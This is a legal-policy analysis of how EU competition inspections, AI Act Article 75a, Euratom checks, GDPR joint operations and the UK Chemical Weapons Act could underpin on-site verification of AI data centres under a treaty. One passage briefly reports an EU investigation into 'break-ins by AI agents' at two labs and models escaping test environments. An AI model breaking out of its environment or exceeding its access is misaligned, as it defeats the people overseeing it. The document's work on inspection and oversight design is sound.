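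Like a treaty inspectorate, the Commission sits above the state and has to get into private buildings. Letting national judges reconsider the need for each inspection could produce different answers across 27 court systems, but letting them check nothing would leave companies with little protection on the day of the visit. The EU worked out a compromise in competition cases and copied it into the AI Act in 2026.

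### Hoechst's refusal in 1987

In January 1987 the Commission ordered an investigation at the German chemical company Hoechst because it suspected several makers of PVC and polyethylene, two common plastics, of fixing prices and sharing out sales. According to the European Court of Justice's *Hoechst AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), officials tried to carry out the investigation on 20, 22 and 23 January. Hoechst refused because it considered the visit an unlawful search without a judge's warrant.

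The Commission imposed a penalty of 1,000 ECU (the accounting currency that preceded the euro) for each day of refusal. Germany's competition authority applied for a search warrant on its behalf, but the Frankfurt local court rejected the application on 12 February because nobody had shown it any facts to justify the suspicion. On 26 March the President of the Court of Justice refused Hoechst's request to suspend the Commission's decisions. The Frankfurt court issued a warrant in the Commission's own name on 31 March, and officials began work on 2 April, 72 days after their first attempt. The penalty totalled 55,000 ECU, a trivial sum for one of Europe's largest chemical companies.

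The Court of Justice later ruled that Commission officials may choose which rooms to enter and which documents and cupboards to see. They may also look for material they cannot identify in advance, which would be essential in an AI inspection because outsiders rarely know what a company calls its training logs. But to force a door or search without the management's permission, they need help from the national authorities and must follow national procedure. The court rejected the Commission's argument that its officials could search without that help or procedure.

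The European Court of Justice also limited what the national judge may examine. The judge may check that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the proposed force is not "arbitrary or excessive" given the subject matter of the investigation, but may not decide whether the investigation is needed.

This left it unclear whether a judge could still refuse a warrant for lack of facts, as the Frankfurt court had done. The judgment also held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises. Three years later, the European Court of Human Rights took a different view in a case brought by the lawyer Niemietz. National judges therefore had good reason to ask whether the limits on their role still applied.

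### What a national judge may ask

The European Court of Justice answered this question in *Roquette Frères* (2002). The Commission suspected Roquette, a French company, of joining a cartel in sodium gluconate, a chemical used in industrial cleaning and concrete. On 14 September 1998, French officials asked the president of the regional court in Lille to authorise entry. They attached little more than the Commission's decision and the *Hoechst* judgment. The judge agreed the same day, and the inspection took place on 16 and 17 September. Roquette cooperated but appealed, arguing that the judge should have seen evidence first.

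Many member states require a judge's approval before officials use force, according to the case note *Case C-94/00, Roquette Frères SA v Directeur général de la concurrence*. The European Court of Justice ruled that the judge must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Commission therefore has to explain what it suspects, how the company is involved, what evidence it is looking for and why it believes its existing information is solid. However, the judge may not demand the evidence the Commission already holds.

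The court let the Commission withhold its evidence because informants might stay silent if their names could reach several national authorities, and because sending files to several countries could delay raids that have to happen at the same time. In Roquette's case, the Commission had described regular secret meetings and what the participants agreed there. The court considered this detailed enough for a judge to conclude that the Commission had evidence.

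The judge must also consider whether force would be proportionate. The judge can refuse if the suspected harm is so small, the company's role so limited or the evidence so peripheral that a forced search would be plainly excessive. If the Commission asks for force before anyone has resisted, it must explain why it could hardly establish the facts otherwise.

A judge who finds the explanation inadequate must quickly ask for more, and the Commission may answer orally. The judge may refuse the application only if the Commission does not answer or its answer is still inadequate.

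This procedure could help with challenge inspections that rest on secret intelligence. An inspectorate could tell a judge that 20,000 chips had arrived at a building whose owner had declared 2,000, and give the delivery dates without naming the source. The judge could test whether the account was specific and consistent. But the judge would still have to take the inspectorate's word that the evidence existed, which is much harder to accept if the evidence came from a rival government.

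Regulation 1/2003, which has governed the Commission's competition inspections since May 2004, put the substance of both rulings into legislation. Under its Article 20(8), the national judge checks that the decision is authentic and that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask for detailed explanations, but may not question the need for the inspection or demand the Commission's file.

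### Entering first and litigating afterwards

A company can challenge the Commission's decision before the EU courts, but the challenge does not by itself suspend the inspection. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the courts grant a suspension only in exceptional circumstances. The company must show that it has an arguable case and that waiting for the main judgment would cause it serious, irreparable damage. The court then weighs the company's interests against the public interest in the inspection. Hoechst failed to get a suspension, as did Nuctech in the dispute over its mailboxes in China.

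An AI developer might have a better argument that an inspection would cause irreparable damage if inspectors proposed to remove a copy of its model weights, because no later judgment could undo a leak. Irreparable damage would be harder to argue if they proposed to count its chips.

If the company eventually wins its challenge to the inspection, the Commission cannot use what it found to prove an infringement. This remedy is valuable in a competition case because the Commission needs the evidence to justify a fine. It would be much less valuable in a treaty inspection, because governments that had learned about a secret training run would act on that knowledge even if a court later ruled against the inspection.

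These reviews are also slow. Roquette waited more than four years after the search for the Court of Justice to explain what the judge in Lille should have been told. A national judge can refer a question to the Court before authorising entry, but the Court warned that the delay and publicity could make the inspection pointless.

### Article 75a of the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted Article 75a into the AI Act and took effect days before the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect premises and gives national judges almost the same role as they have in competition cases. The similarity was deliberate, or at least apparent during the negotiations, when Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the powers in a draft by the member states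 as comparable to those in competition law. An earlier version had required the AI Office to open an investigation when it had a reasonable suspicion, but this draft let it choose whether to do so.

The AI Office is legally the Commission, under a definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. Its inspection powers cover two kinds of AI systems. The first kind is built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The second kind is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

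A recruitment firm that builds a screening tool on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority instead. So would companies that make AI systems for critical infrastructure or AI systems related to products such as medical devices, even if they also built the underlying model. These exceptions do not apply to systems within a very large platform or search engine.

The table sets out the AI Office's main powers and what they might be worth at an AI site.

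| Power under Article 75a | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Enter business premises, land or property | Visiting offices and server halls | Only the operator's own sites, and only in the EU |
| Examine books, data and other material on any medium | Reading logs and settings | The material must be relevant to the AI Office's tasks |
| Copy data and records | Preserving logs before anyone can edit them | No express power to take away the originals |
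| Question staff and record their answers | Asking an engineer to explain a job list | Questions must relate to the subject of the inspection |
| Seal premises, books and records | Keeping a server hall closed overnight | Only for as long as the inspection requires |
| Order access to an AI system, with explanations | Watching the system in operation | Covers AI systems, not models as such |
| Order the company to keep data | Stopping routine deletion of logs | Relies on the company to obey |

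The order to keep data may be the most useful of these for AI, because the AI Office can issue it without visiting the site. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors, and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules.

The restriction to the operator's own premises could hinder inspections, since many AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. The EU's general law on product inspections covers premises that a firm merely uses for its business, so it might reach a rented server hall. But under the recitals to the 2026 amendment, the AI Office may not use a general power to escape the limits of a more specific one. A cloud company could therefore dispute whether Article 75a lets officials into its building to examine the machines a customer rents.

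### How an inspection would proceed

The AI Office must inform the national market surveillance authority before an inspection. It must tell the company the inspection's subject and purpose, the possible fines, and its right to go to the Court of Justice. The article sets no notice period, and the general powers it builds on include unannounced visits.

If anyone obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help and, where appropriate, call in the police. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it, and may do so in advance as a precaution. The judge must "promptly" verify that the coercive measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive", though the article sets no deadline in hours. As in competition law, the judge may ask about the grounds for suspicion, the seriousness of the suspected breach and the company's part in it, but may not review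 whether the inspection is necessary or demand the file.

The AI Office can also impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company refuses to submit to an inspection ordered by decision. This is a far heavier threat than Hoechst faced, but a developer hiding a valuable training run might still accept it for a week. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the payments.

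The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it may use its powers before opening one. The European Parliament and Council also did not expressly make suspicion a condition of entry. On paper, officials could therefore make a routine visit to a company they had no reason to suspect.

That may work only while the company cooperates. If it refused and national law required a judge's approval, a judge who followed the Roquette ruling would look for reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which a random draw does not provide. A treaty statute that borrowed Article 75a would need to state that selection under a neutral plan is enough for a routine inspection. The judge could then check the draw, as judges do for American administrative warrants, and still leave the question of necessity to the inspectorate.

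### The gap for general-purpose models

Article 75a concerns AI systems. The Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models through Articles 91 and 92, which let it demand documents and evaluate models but give it no right to enter a building. An official could visit a developer's office to check how its chatbot works, but would have no express power to enter a data centre to check whether the model behind the chatbot met the Act's rules on large-scale risks.

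The boundary may be less firm in practice, because a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on its model, so records about the model could be relevant to an inspection of the system. Article 75a also allows information from an inspection to be used for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole. However, the Court of Justice has held in competition cases that the Commission may not rely on evidence unrelated to an inspection's stated subject, although it may open a new inquiry into what it found. Records of a model still in training would be especially hard to connect with a system already on the market.

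The AI Office also has little to inspect, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 require chatbots to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes to carry labels. Officials can check most of this without visiting a company's premises.

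### No inspection announced so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any on-site inspection under Article 75a. Its first known enforcement step was the round of information requests in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a tool used before formal proceedings.

In October the Commission took up the break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Commissioner Virkkunen called a meeting of the AI Office's scientific panel on 9 October and later confirmed an investigation into the two companies. As part of the investigation, the AI Office asked for information on security, outside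 evaluation and monitoring. These subjects closely match those of the August requests, so the article may be describing the same letters.

Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in this case. Some argue that it does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission would gain authority over a test only after it had gone wrong, whereas a treaty inspectorate would need access much earlier.

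### Euratom's three-day order

The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, set up an older EU inspection system that leaves national judges out of the decision. The system is closer in purpose to the AI proposals than competition law is, because Commission inspectors check that operators use nuclear material as they declared. Operators must report the basic technical characteristics of their installations and keep records of the material.

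Article 81 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people connected with nuclear material, as far as the checks require. They do not need to suspect anyone of wrongdoing. The Commission consults a state before an inspector's first assignment there, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The state may send officials to accompany the inspector, but they must not cause delay.

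If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission may issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. National authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

National law must still provide a way to enforce European inspection orders. When the United Kingdom was a member, its rules let the High Court register a Euratom inspection order and make any order it thought fit, against any person, to give effect to it. A British judge could therefore direct a plant manager to open the gate without having to decide whether the inspection was a good idea.

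Three days is too long to meet the 24-hour deadline in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but the emergency order could meet it. The order would suit data centre inspections because the danger of delay is easy to explain. However, an AI inspectorate might call every case urgent, and emergency orders would then become the normal procedure. A treaty could discourage this by requiring the inspectorate to publish how often it used emergency orders and how often the court later refused to approve them.

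Euratom's checks do not cover material that is being specially processed for defence or is in a military establishment under an operational plan. An AI treaty with a similar exemption would leave out some of the clusters that rival governments most want to see.

### Who would play the part of the Court of Justice

If a treaty inspectorate took over the AI Office's role, most of the European arrangement could stay as it is. The inspectorate would decide whether to inspect, and a national judge would check any use of force. But nobody could review the inspectorate's decision.

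| Task | Competition law and Article 75a | Euratom | AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to inspect | Commission | Commission | Treaty inspectorate |
| Approving force | National judge, where national law requires one | President of the Court of Justice | National judge |
| Reviewing the decision | EU courts | EU courts | No existing court |

This gap could also undermine the national judge's role. In Roquette's case, the Court of Justice relied partly on its own power to review the Commission when explaining how EU law protected companies. Without a higher court to provide that review, a national judge barred from considering whether an inspection was needed would have to accept that no court could consider it.

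European judges have already rejected something similar. The UN Security Council had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, so the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, mainly because he had had no effective way to contest it in court. An inspection lasting a few days is a much smaller burden than an indefinite asset freeze, so judges might tolerate weaker review. A treaty's drafters should not count on that, especially if inspectors would stay for years.

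The International Court of Justice in The Hague could not easily take on the work, because only states can bring cases there and a full case usually takes years. A company would have to persuade its government to sue, and that government might have agreed to the inspection.

States could create a small tribunal in the treaty, with judges on call and a deadline like Euratom's. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers some precedent for letting companies use such a body. A company with a contract to explore the deep seabed can bring certain disputes with the International Seabed Authority before a chamber of the Convention's tribunal in Hamburg. Seabed companies accept these rules when they sign their contracts, and AI developers could accept similar rules as a condition of a licence. However, the United States has never joined the Convention, and an AI treaty without the United States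 would achieve very little.

A political body could screen inspection requests instead. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. This process is fast, and no single state can block an inspection to protect itself, as it could under the unanimous approval that Scher and colleagues would require. But because the council's members are governments with their own interests and the company has no right to be heard, such a body would be a poor substitute for a court, though a useful safeguard against malicious accusations.

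The remaining option is to give national judges a larger role and accept that they will sometimes disagree with the inspectorate. The United States would probably insist on this for challenge inspections, because Congress could not order an American judge to ignore a lack of probable cause when a tribunal abroad had approved the visit. In China, where the Communist Party leads the courts, a judge's approval would give a company little independent protection, but requiring it would be unlikely to delay an inspection the government wanted to allow.

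The lack of a higher court matters less for routine inspections, because a national judge can check a random draw and the limits of a visit without reviewing anyone's reasons for suspicion. For challenge inspections, a new tribunal would be the best replacement for the Court of Justice, but states could start without one if their own judges had full power to review the grounds for entry and could do so within the treaty's deadline.

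## Foreign inspectors, regulator independence and limits on sharing findings

A judge can approve entry only by people the law allows to enter, and most regulators' statutes allow only the regulator's own staff. A government that wants treaty inspectors to use a regulator's power of entry has to change who holds that power. It must also decide whether the regulator may take orders from ministers or a treaty body, and which other governments may see what the inspectors find.

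### Joint operations under Article 62 of the GDPR

EU data protection law already lets one country's officials investigate in another. Under Article 62 of the GDPR, regulators from several countries can carry out joint operations. The host regulator may give visiting staff its own investigative powers, which can include entry, if its national law allows this and the regulator sending them agrees. If the host country's law permits, the visitors may instead use the powers they have at home. In both cases they may act only under the guidance and in the presence of the host regulator's staff. The host country's law applies to them, and the host state must pay for any damage they cause, although it can reclaim the money from the state that sent them.

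A regulator has a right to take part if the company has establishments in the regulator's country and in others, or if the company's use of data is likely to substantially affect many people in the regulator's country. In its guidance on the procedure, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2022), on which the heads of these regulators sit, explains that regulators may also join forces voluntarily on a national case.

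EU data protection regulators rarely carry out joint operations. The EDPB (2023) counted five since the GDPR took effect in 2018, involving regulators from seven countries. Over the same period, regulators sent each other 971 formal requests for assistance and 12,313 informal ones. No regulator had used a joint operation to check whether a company was obeying an order made in another country, which is the use closest to treaty verification. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) repeated the count and concluded that regulators still made no significant use of the procedure. After a meeting in Dublin in July 2026, the EDPB was still arguing that greater use would help regulators pool resources.

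Most regulators that had never run a joint operation told the EDPB that their cases had not called for one. Three said they lacked the resources, and one complained of long preparations and paperwork. Austria's regulator pointed out that Austrian law contained no provision implementing Article 62, and Belgium's also cited legal obstacles. Among the few regulators with experience, three that had worked together on one important case were very positive about it, while another found the procedure impractical because of language difficulties and arguments over protocols.

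These figures are weak evidence against foreign inspectors as such, because a regulator that trusts its counterpart abroad can ask it to inspect, and the formal procedure gives the counterpart one month to reply. Similarly, under Article 75a(5) of the AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a national authority may carry out an inspection on the AI Office's behalf, using its powers under national law. Relying on the counterpart would be close to useless between rivals. The United States would not accept a Chinese official's word that a data centre near Beijing was complying, so its own inspectors would need to be present.

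Austria's experience is more worrying for a treaty. The GDPR binds member states directly, yet Austria still had no national rule for giving visiting officials powers more than five years after the regulation took effect. A treaty that left this step to each state without a deadline could easily have the same result.

Article 62 itself could not admit treaty inspectors, because it covers only the staff of other data protection regulators. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) has lacked the whole chapter on cooperation, including Article 62, since 31 December 2020. Ofcom could conceivably authorise a foreign engineer to enter premises, but only to do Ofcom's own work under the Online Safety Act.

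### Treaty inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996

Section 25 of the UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* created a separate power for chemical inspections, which a minister can authorise without a judge's approval. The authorisation must describe the area, state the type of inspection and name every inspector. For a challenge inspection, it must also name any observer, a representative of the accusing state who may accompany the team.

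The named inspectors then have whatever rights of access the Convention's Verification Annex gives them, so Parliament did not have to restate those rights in British terms. If states amend the Convention, a minister can adapt the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* by order, subject to parliamentary control. An AI law drafted this way could, like the American radio statute, keep up with changes to the treaty it implements.

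The authorisation also covers maintaining, replacing and adjusting instruments, as far as the Convention allows. While an instrument is in place, anyone who interferes with it without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. British data protection and online safety law has no clear equivalent to protect the instruments that the AI proposals would leave on site.

A domestic escort accompanies the team and can ask the police for help, and officers may use reasonable force to let the inspection go ahead. The occupier can insist on seeing a copy of the authorisation. Obstructing the inspectors carries only a fine, which would do little to deter a large AI company, but this weak penalty matters less because the police can use force.

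Until the inspection is over, no court may question the authorisation or hear a case that would delay the visit. In the United States, by contrast, officials must go to a judge if the owner refuses. Parliament did keep a judicial check on more drastic action under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*. If somebody ignores an order to destroy a suspected chemical weapons plant, officials need a warrant from a justice of the peace before they can enter and destroy it themselves.

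Barring legal challenges during a visit is probably defensible for a chemical works, where most inspections end within days and the company can sue afterwards. It would be much harder to defend for an AI data centre with resident inspectors, because the bar would last as long as the inspectors stayed. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against states whose companies had no prompt way to challenge an inspection. A statute for continuous monitoring could solve this by requiring the minister to renew the authorisation every month and letting the operator challenge each renewal.

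Treaty inspectors also have much of a diplomat's legal protection in the UK. They are immune from arrest, prosecution and, with a few exceptions, civil suits. British officials may not search or seize their papers, samples or approved equipment. The OPCW's Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity from the courts.

Inviolable equipment would cause more argument at an AI site than at a chemical works, because a device that measures network traffic might also be able to copy model weights, and the host could not open it to check when the inspectors left. Both sides would need to examine the device beforehand or build it together.

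| | Article 62 of the GDPR | Chemical Weapons Act 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may come | Staff of another country's data protection regulator | OPCW inspectors named by a minister |
| Source of their powers | The host regulator or, if host law permits, their own law | The Convention's Verification Annex |
| Role of domestic officials | Guide the visitors and stay with them | Escort the team and call the police if needed |
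| Court approval | Depends on national law | None, and no challenge until the visit ends |
| If a visitor breaks the law | The host country's law applies | The visitor is immune unless the OPCW waives immunity |

The role of domestic officials is the most important difference for an AI treaty. A host regulator that guides foreign inspectors can steer them away from the server racks they came to see. Under the British Act, an escort has to help the inspection go ahead, and the inspectors' rights come from the treaty that the Act implements.

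### Whether an independent regulator can take a treaty's orders

In Britain, a government department employs the escort for chemical inspections, in a body that ministers can direct. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority* describes this body, which gathers declarations from industry, facilitates OPCW visits, issues licences and helps to develop policy.

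Ministers cannot do this with a data protection regulator, so such a regulator may be unsuitable as the national authority for an AI treaty.

1. A national authority has to carry out what its state has promised, including admitting inspectors to a site that somebody else chose, by a deadline that somebody else set.
2. If a dispute arises during a visit, the government decides what position the state takes, and the national authority has to follow it.
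3. Under Article 52 of the GDPR, data protection regulators must act with complete independence, and their members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody".
4. A data protection regulator that became the national authority would therefore sooner or later have to break either Article 52 or the treaty.

EU judges have read the independence rule strictly. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany, where regional governments supervised some of the regulators, and held that the mere risk of political influence breached the rule in force before the GDPR. Austria lost a similar case in 2012. Its regulator's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had an unlimited right to information about its work. The EU's treaties also require independent supervision of data protection, so a member state could not remove it with an ordinary statute. The British Parliament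 could change its own version of Article 52, but the EU considers a regulator's independence when it decides whether personal data may flow freely to another country.

The argument's weak point is its use of Article 52. The article protects regulators' independence when they perform tasks and use powers under the GDPR, which don't include counting chips for an AI treaty. A regulator given treaty powers by a separate statute could take instructions on the treaty and remain independent on data protection. The British government seems comfortable with this kind of arrangement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers set priorities that regulators must take into account, and direct regulators where national security requires it. Those regulators include the Information Commission, which regulates cloud providers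 under the same regime.

Keeping the two jobs apart might still be difficult, because the regulator would often be inspecting AI companies for the treaty while investigating the same companies over personal data. A minister who controlled the treaty budget could hint that the regulator should be lenient with a company the government wanted to attract. Under the 2010 ruling, the company's critics would not have to prove that anybody had given in to such a hint.

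A separate unit inside the regulator would reduce this risk only slightly. If the unit answered to a minister, the regulator would house officials who took outside orders, much as in the Austrian case. If it answered to the head of the regulator, the head could refuse to cooperate with an inspection and so put the state in breach of the treaty. Strict separation would also prevent the unit from sharing the regulator's staff and files, which are the main reason to put it there. Most regulators told the EDPB that their resources were insufficient, so few have staff to spare.

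A statutory duty is a better answer, because a regulator that obeys the law is not taking instructions. The GDPR already gives regulators many duties, including the duty to invite one another to joint operations. Parliament could require the regulator to send an escort within 24 hours whenever the published draw selected a site. Nobody would need to give the regulator an order, so routine inspections would conflict little with Article 52.

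Challenge inspections involve more judgement. The host state may have to negotiate the perimeter of the site, decide which equipment to cover from view for national security, and answer another government's accusation. A statute cannot settle all of that in advance. Ministers should make these decisions because they are accountable for foreign policy. If an independent regulator made them, other states would still hold the government responsible for the result.

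Telecoms regulators are better placed to take this work on. EU telecoms law also forbids them to take instructions in the tasks it gives them, but it allows supervision under a country's constitution. In the UK, the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct much of Ofcom's work on networks and radio spectrum for certain reasons, including to comply with the UK's international obligations. Ofcom can therefore already receive orders about a treaty without losing its independence in other work. Parliament would need to extend that power to AI inspections, but the principle is already in law.

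Telecoms companies have accepted this kind of direction for more than 20 years. AI developers might object more strongly, because a minister could use it to single out one laboratory. A government could reassure developers by publishing its directions and limiting their scope to how the regulator helps the treaty inspectors, rather than which companies the inspectors visit.

### Purpose limits on findings

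Regulators can make a company hand over information that it would never give to a competitor or a foreign government. Legislatures usually justify this power by a particular aim, and often let officials use the information only for that aim, a restriction called a purpose limit. This differs from a duty of confidentiality, because an official could keep a file secret and still break a purpose limit by using it to start a tax investigation.

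Purpose limits are partly about fairness, because the company could not refuse the inspection. They also encourage engineers to speak openly, because what they tell a safety inspector will not be used in an unrelated case. But officials may learn of something serious and be unable to act. In a 1992 competition case involving Spanish banks, the Court of Justice applied much the same compromise to national authorities as it applies to the European Commission's own inspectors. The national authorities could not use the Commission's information as evidence in their own cases, but they could open a new investigation because of it.

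Article 75a(8) of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows officials to use information collected under the article only for the purposes of the Act. When outside experts help the AI Office with monitoring, the Office must share their findings with the relevant national authorities, but the purpose limit still applies.

Suppose AI Office officials inspecting a chatbot found logs of a training run far above a treaty's limit. They could use the logs to check whether the company had met its duties under the Act, but could not send them to a treaty inspectorate to prove a breach of the treaty. If the EU itself joined the treaty, they might be allowed to, because agreements that the EU concludes take precedence over its ordinary legislation. A treaty that only member states joined would not have that effect. Either way, amending paragraph 8 to mention the treaty would be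 safer than asking a court to read an exception into it.

Even regulators within the EU lack clear rules for sharing information. *EDPB calls for legal basis for cross-regulatory information sharing* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC), reports that the EDPB called at its Dublin meeting for a clear legal basis for sharing between regulators with different responsibilities. If European regulators want that basis for sharing with one another, they would also need one for sharing with an international body.

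Section 32 of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* restricts the disclosure of information about a business obtained under the Act or the Chemical Weapons Convention. While the business continues, nobody may disclose the information without its consent, except for a listed purpose. The listed purposes include anything done for the Convention, so officials can send the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons what it needs. They also include criminal investigations, import and export controls, public emergencies and the security of the United Kingdom. The security exception is broad, and under a similar rule for AI inspection, a foreign company with a British laboratory would have reason to ask whether the intelligence agencies could see its files.

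Unlawful disclosure carries up to two years in prison, a much heavier penalty than the fine for obstructing an inspection. But this mainly deters British officials, because British prosecutors could not act against a treaty inspector who leaked a company's secrets unless the OPCW waived the inspector's immunity. The inspectors who would learn most about an AI laboratory would therefore be the least exposed to British criminal law, so it is more important that they never receive secrets such as model weights.

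### The British plan to limit sharing abroad

As introduced in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill allowed regulators to share information with authorities in any country. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the recipient had to appear to have public functions like those of a British cyber regulator, or functions concerning related matters such as security. The regulator could share only what was relevant and proportionate to a permitted purpose, such as cyber security or national security.

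In October 2026 the government proposed to narrow this. Telecompaper reports that the proposal would restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The limit may be separate from the amendment on AI incidents that the government tabled on 19 October, and its wording could still change.

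The proposal would let British regulators share findings with partners in 35 countries: the 30 EEA states (the 27 EU states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the four other Five Eyes members. China is not among them, and neither are Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the world's advanced chips and memory. If Ofcom inspected a British data centre under the Bill, it could not use this route to show Chinese officials the results, even though reassuring China might be the main purpose of an AI treaty.

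An international inspectorate might not qualify either. It could have its headquarters in The Hague or Geneva, inside the permitted area, but it would answer to all the treaty's members. The final wording would determine whether it counted as a partner in the Netherlands or Switzerland. A regulator would also have to explain how checking a limit on training runs served cyber security or national security. National security is the more plausible argument, but a company's lawyers could contest it.

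Limits on sharing information further would be another obstacle. The Bill as first presented to Parliament generally allowed a recipient to pass information on only to British public authorities, unless the source and any business or individual identified in the information consented. An inspectorate that followed this rule could not report its findings on a British laboratory to the treaty's other members without the laboratory's permission.

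The government has good reason for the restriction, because security inspectors learn how a data centre detects intruders and where its defences are weak, and a hostile state could use that knowledge to attack it. A treaty inspectorate needs only chip counts, records of training runs and electricity readings, so a treaty statute could list those facts and allow regulators to share them with the inspectorate despite the limits in the Bill. Officials would have to file those facts separately from security details from the start, because one inspection report could contain both a chip count and a description of the alarm system.

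Information could also flow the other way, from a treaty visit to a domestic regulator. A data protection official escorting treaty inspectors might notice that a company was unlawfully training a model on medical records. The official's employer is responsible for enforcing the GDPR, so the official could hardly ignore this. Companies would soon treat every treaty visit as a data protection inspection and show the inspectors as little as possible. An AI statute could prevent this by letting domestic authorities use what an escort sees only in cases of serious crime, and by choosing escorts from a body that has no power to fine the company for anything else.

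## Whether the powers can be extended to treaty inspections

A government that wants to start AI inspections quickly might argue that it needs no new law, because its data protection and telecoms regulators can already enter buildings full of computers. This argument depends on seven assumptions.

1. The powers reach the sites that treaty inspectors need to visit.
2. Their legal purpose covers checking whether a company complies with a treaty.
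3. Officials can use them without suspecting a breach.
4. Officials can use them within the treaty's deadlines.
5. Courts would approve their use.
6. Foreign inspectors may take part.
7. The regulator may act for the state.

All seven premises must hold for the same power. Supporting each premise with a different statute makes the argument look stronger than it is. The FCC, for example, can inspect American radio stations without suspicion and may check that they comply with treaties, but this power covers only radio. British network security inspectors can enter without suspicion or a fixed notice period, but only to check security.

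### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The premise about sites is true of many large commercial data centres in the EU, and will be true in the UK once its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes effect. Scher and Thiergart doubt that data centres are the right target and would rather track chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the power data centres use goes to work other than AI, and they point out that some large sites run a government's classified networks. A legislature could meet this objection by giving inspectors a right to enter any data centre and using a register of chips to decide which ones they visit.

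A register can't list clusters that nobody has declared. To find those, Baker and colleagues suggest using infrared satellite images, social media posts, and documents from the firms that supply data centre equipment. They also suggest checking that declared data centres contain no hidden rooms. These methods might locate a building, but if it is registered as a warehouse, a telecoms regulator probably has no right to enter it.

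An official who enters a building for a purpose outside the statute acts unlawfully, however good the purpose, so the regulators can't use their powers for treaty inspections unless the statute covers them. The best case that it already does rests on a section of the *Data Protection Act 2018* on inspecting personal data in accordance with international obligations. A minister could argue that this section applies because an AI treaty is an international obligation and training datasets contain personal data. But the section is about inspecting the data, and it would be a stretch to describe a chip count that way. Its predecessor covered shared European police and customs databases. The section does show that Parliament is willing to give a regulator inspection duties under international agreements, provided it does so expressly in statute.

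A minister can also direct Ofcom to help meet the UK's international obligations. That doesn't solve the problem either, because Ofcom can only carry out a direction using the powers it already has.

Officials can carry out most audits and many inspections without suspecting wrongdoing, as long as the company cooperates. If it refuses, a British judge will usually look for suspicion or for disobedience to an earlier notice. Supporters of extending these powers to treaty inspections could reply that companies seldom refuse, and chemical weapons inspections give them some evidence. The UK received five in 2025, all completed without incident, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), whose yearly figures add up to 227 since 1997. But those plants probably had nothing to hide, and the inspectors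 could have called the police, so the record is a poor guide to how a developer would behave if it had a secret training run worth billions of dollars.

The British powers that allow forced entry are poorly suited to the deadlines of treaty inspections. The *Data Protection Act 2018* requires seven days' notice, or 168 hours, compared with 120 hours for most chemical plants. A government could ask a judge to waive the notice because logs are always easy to delete. But it would have to show at every visit that the normal procedure was unsuitable, and a judge would eventually question routine exceptions to a procedure that Parliament had made the norm.

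Courts would probably approve random inspections if a statute specifically authorised them. American law already does this for the chemical industry, and Canada's chemical weapons Act (*Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*, 2013) has a section headed "Warrant required where refusal of entry". Permanent inspectors and accusations based on secret evidence are harder cases. Judges have mostly dealt with visits that last hours or days. Regular renewal of the authorisation would help with permanent inspectors but not with secret evidence. A judge can only apply the statute, so a court's approval can't supply a purpose that the statute lacks.

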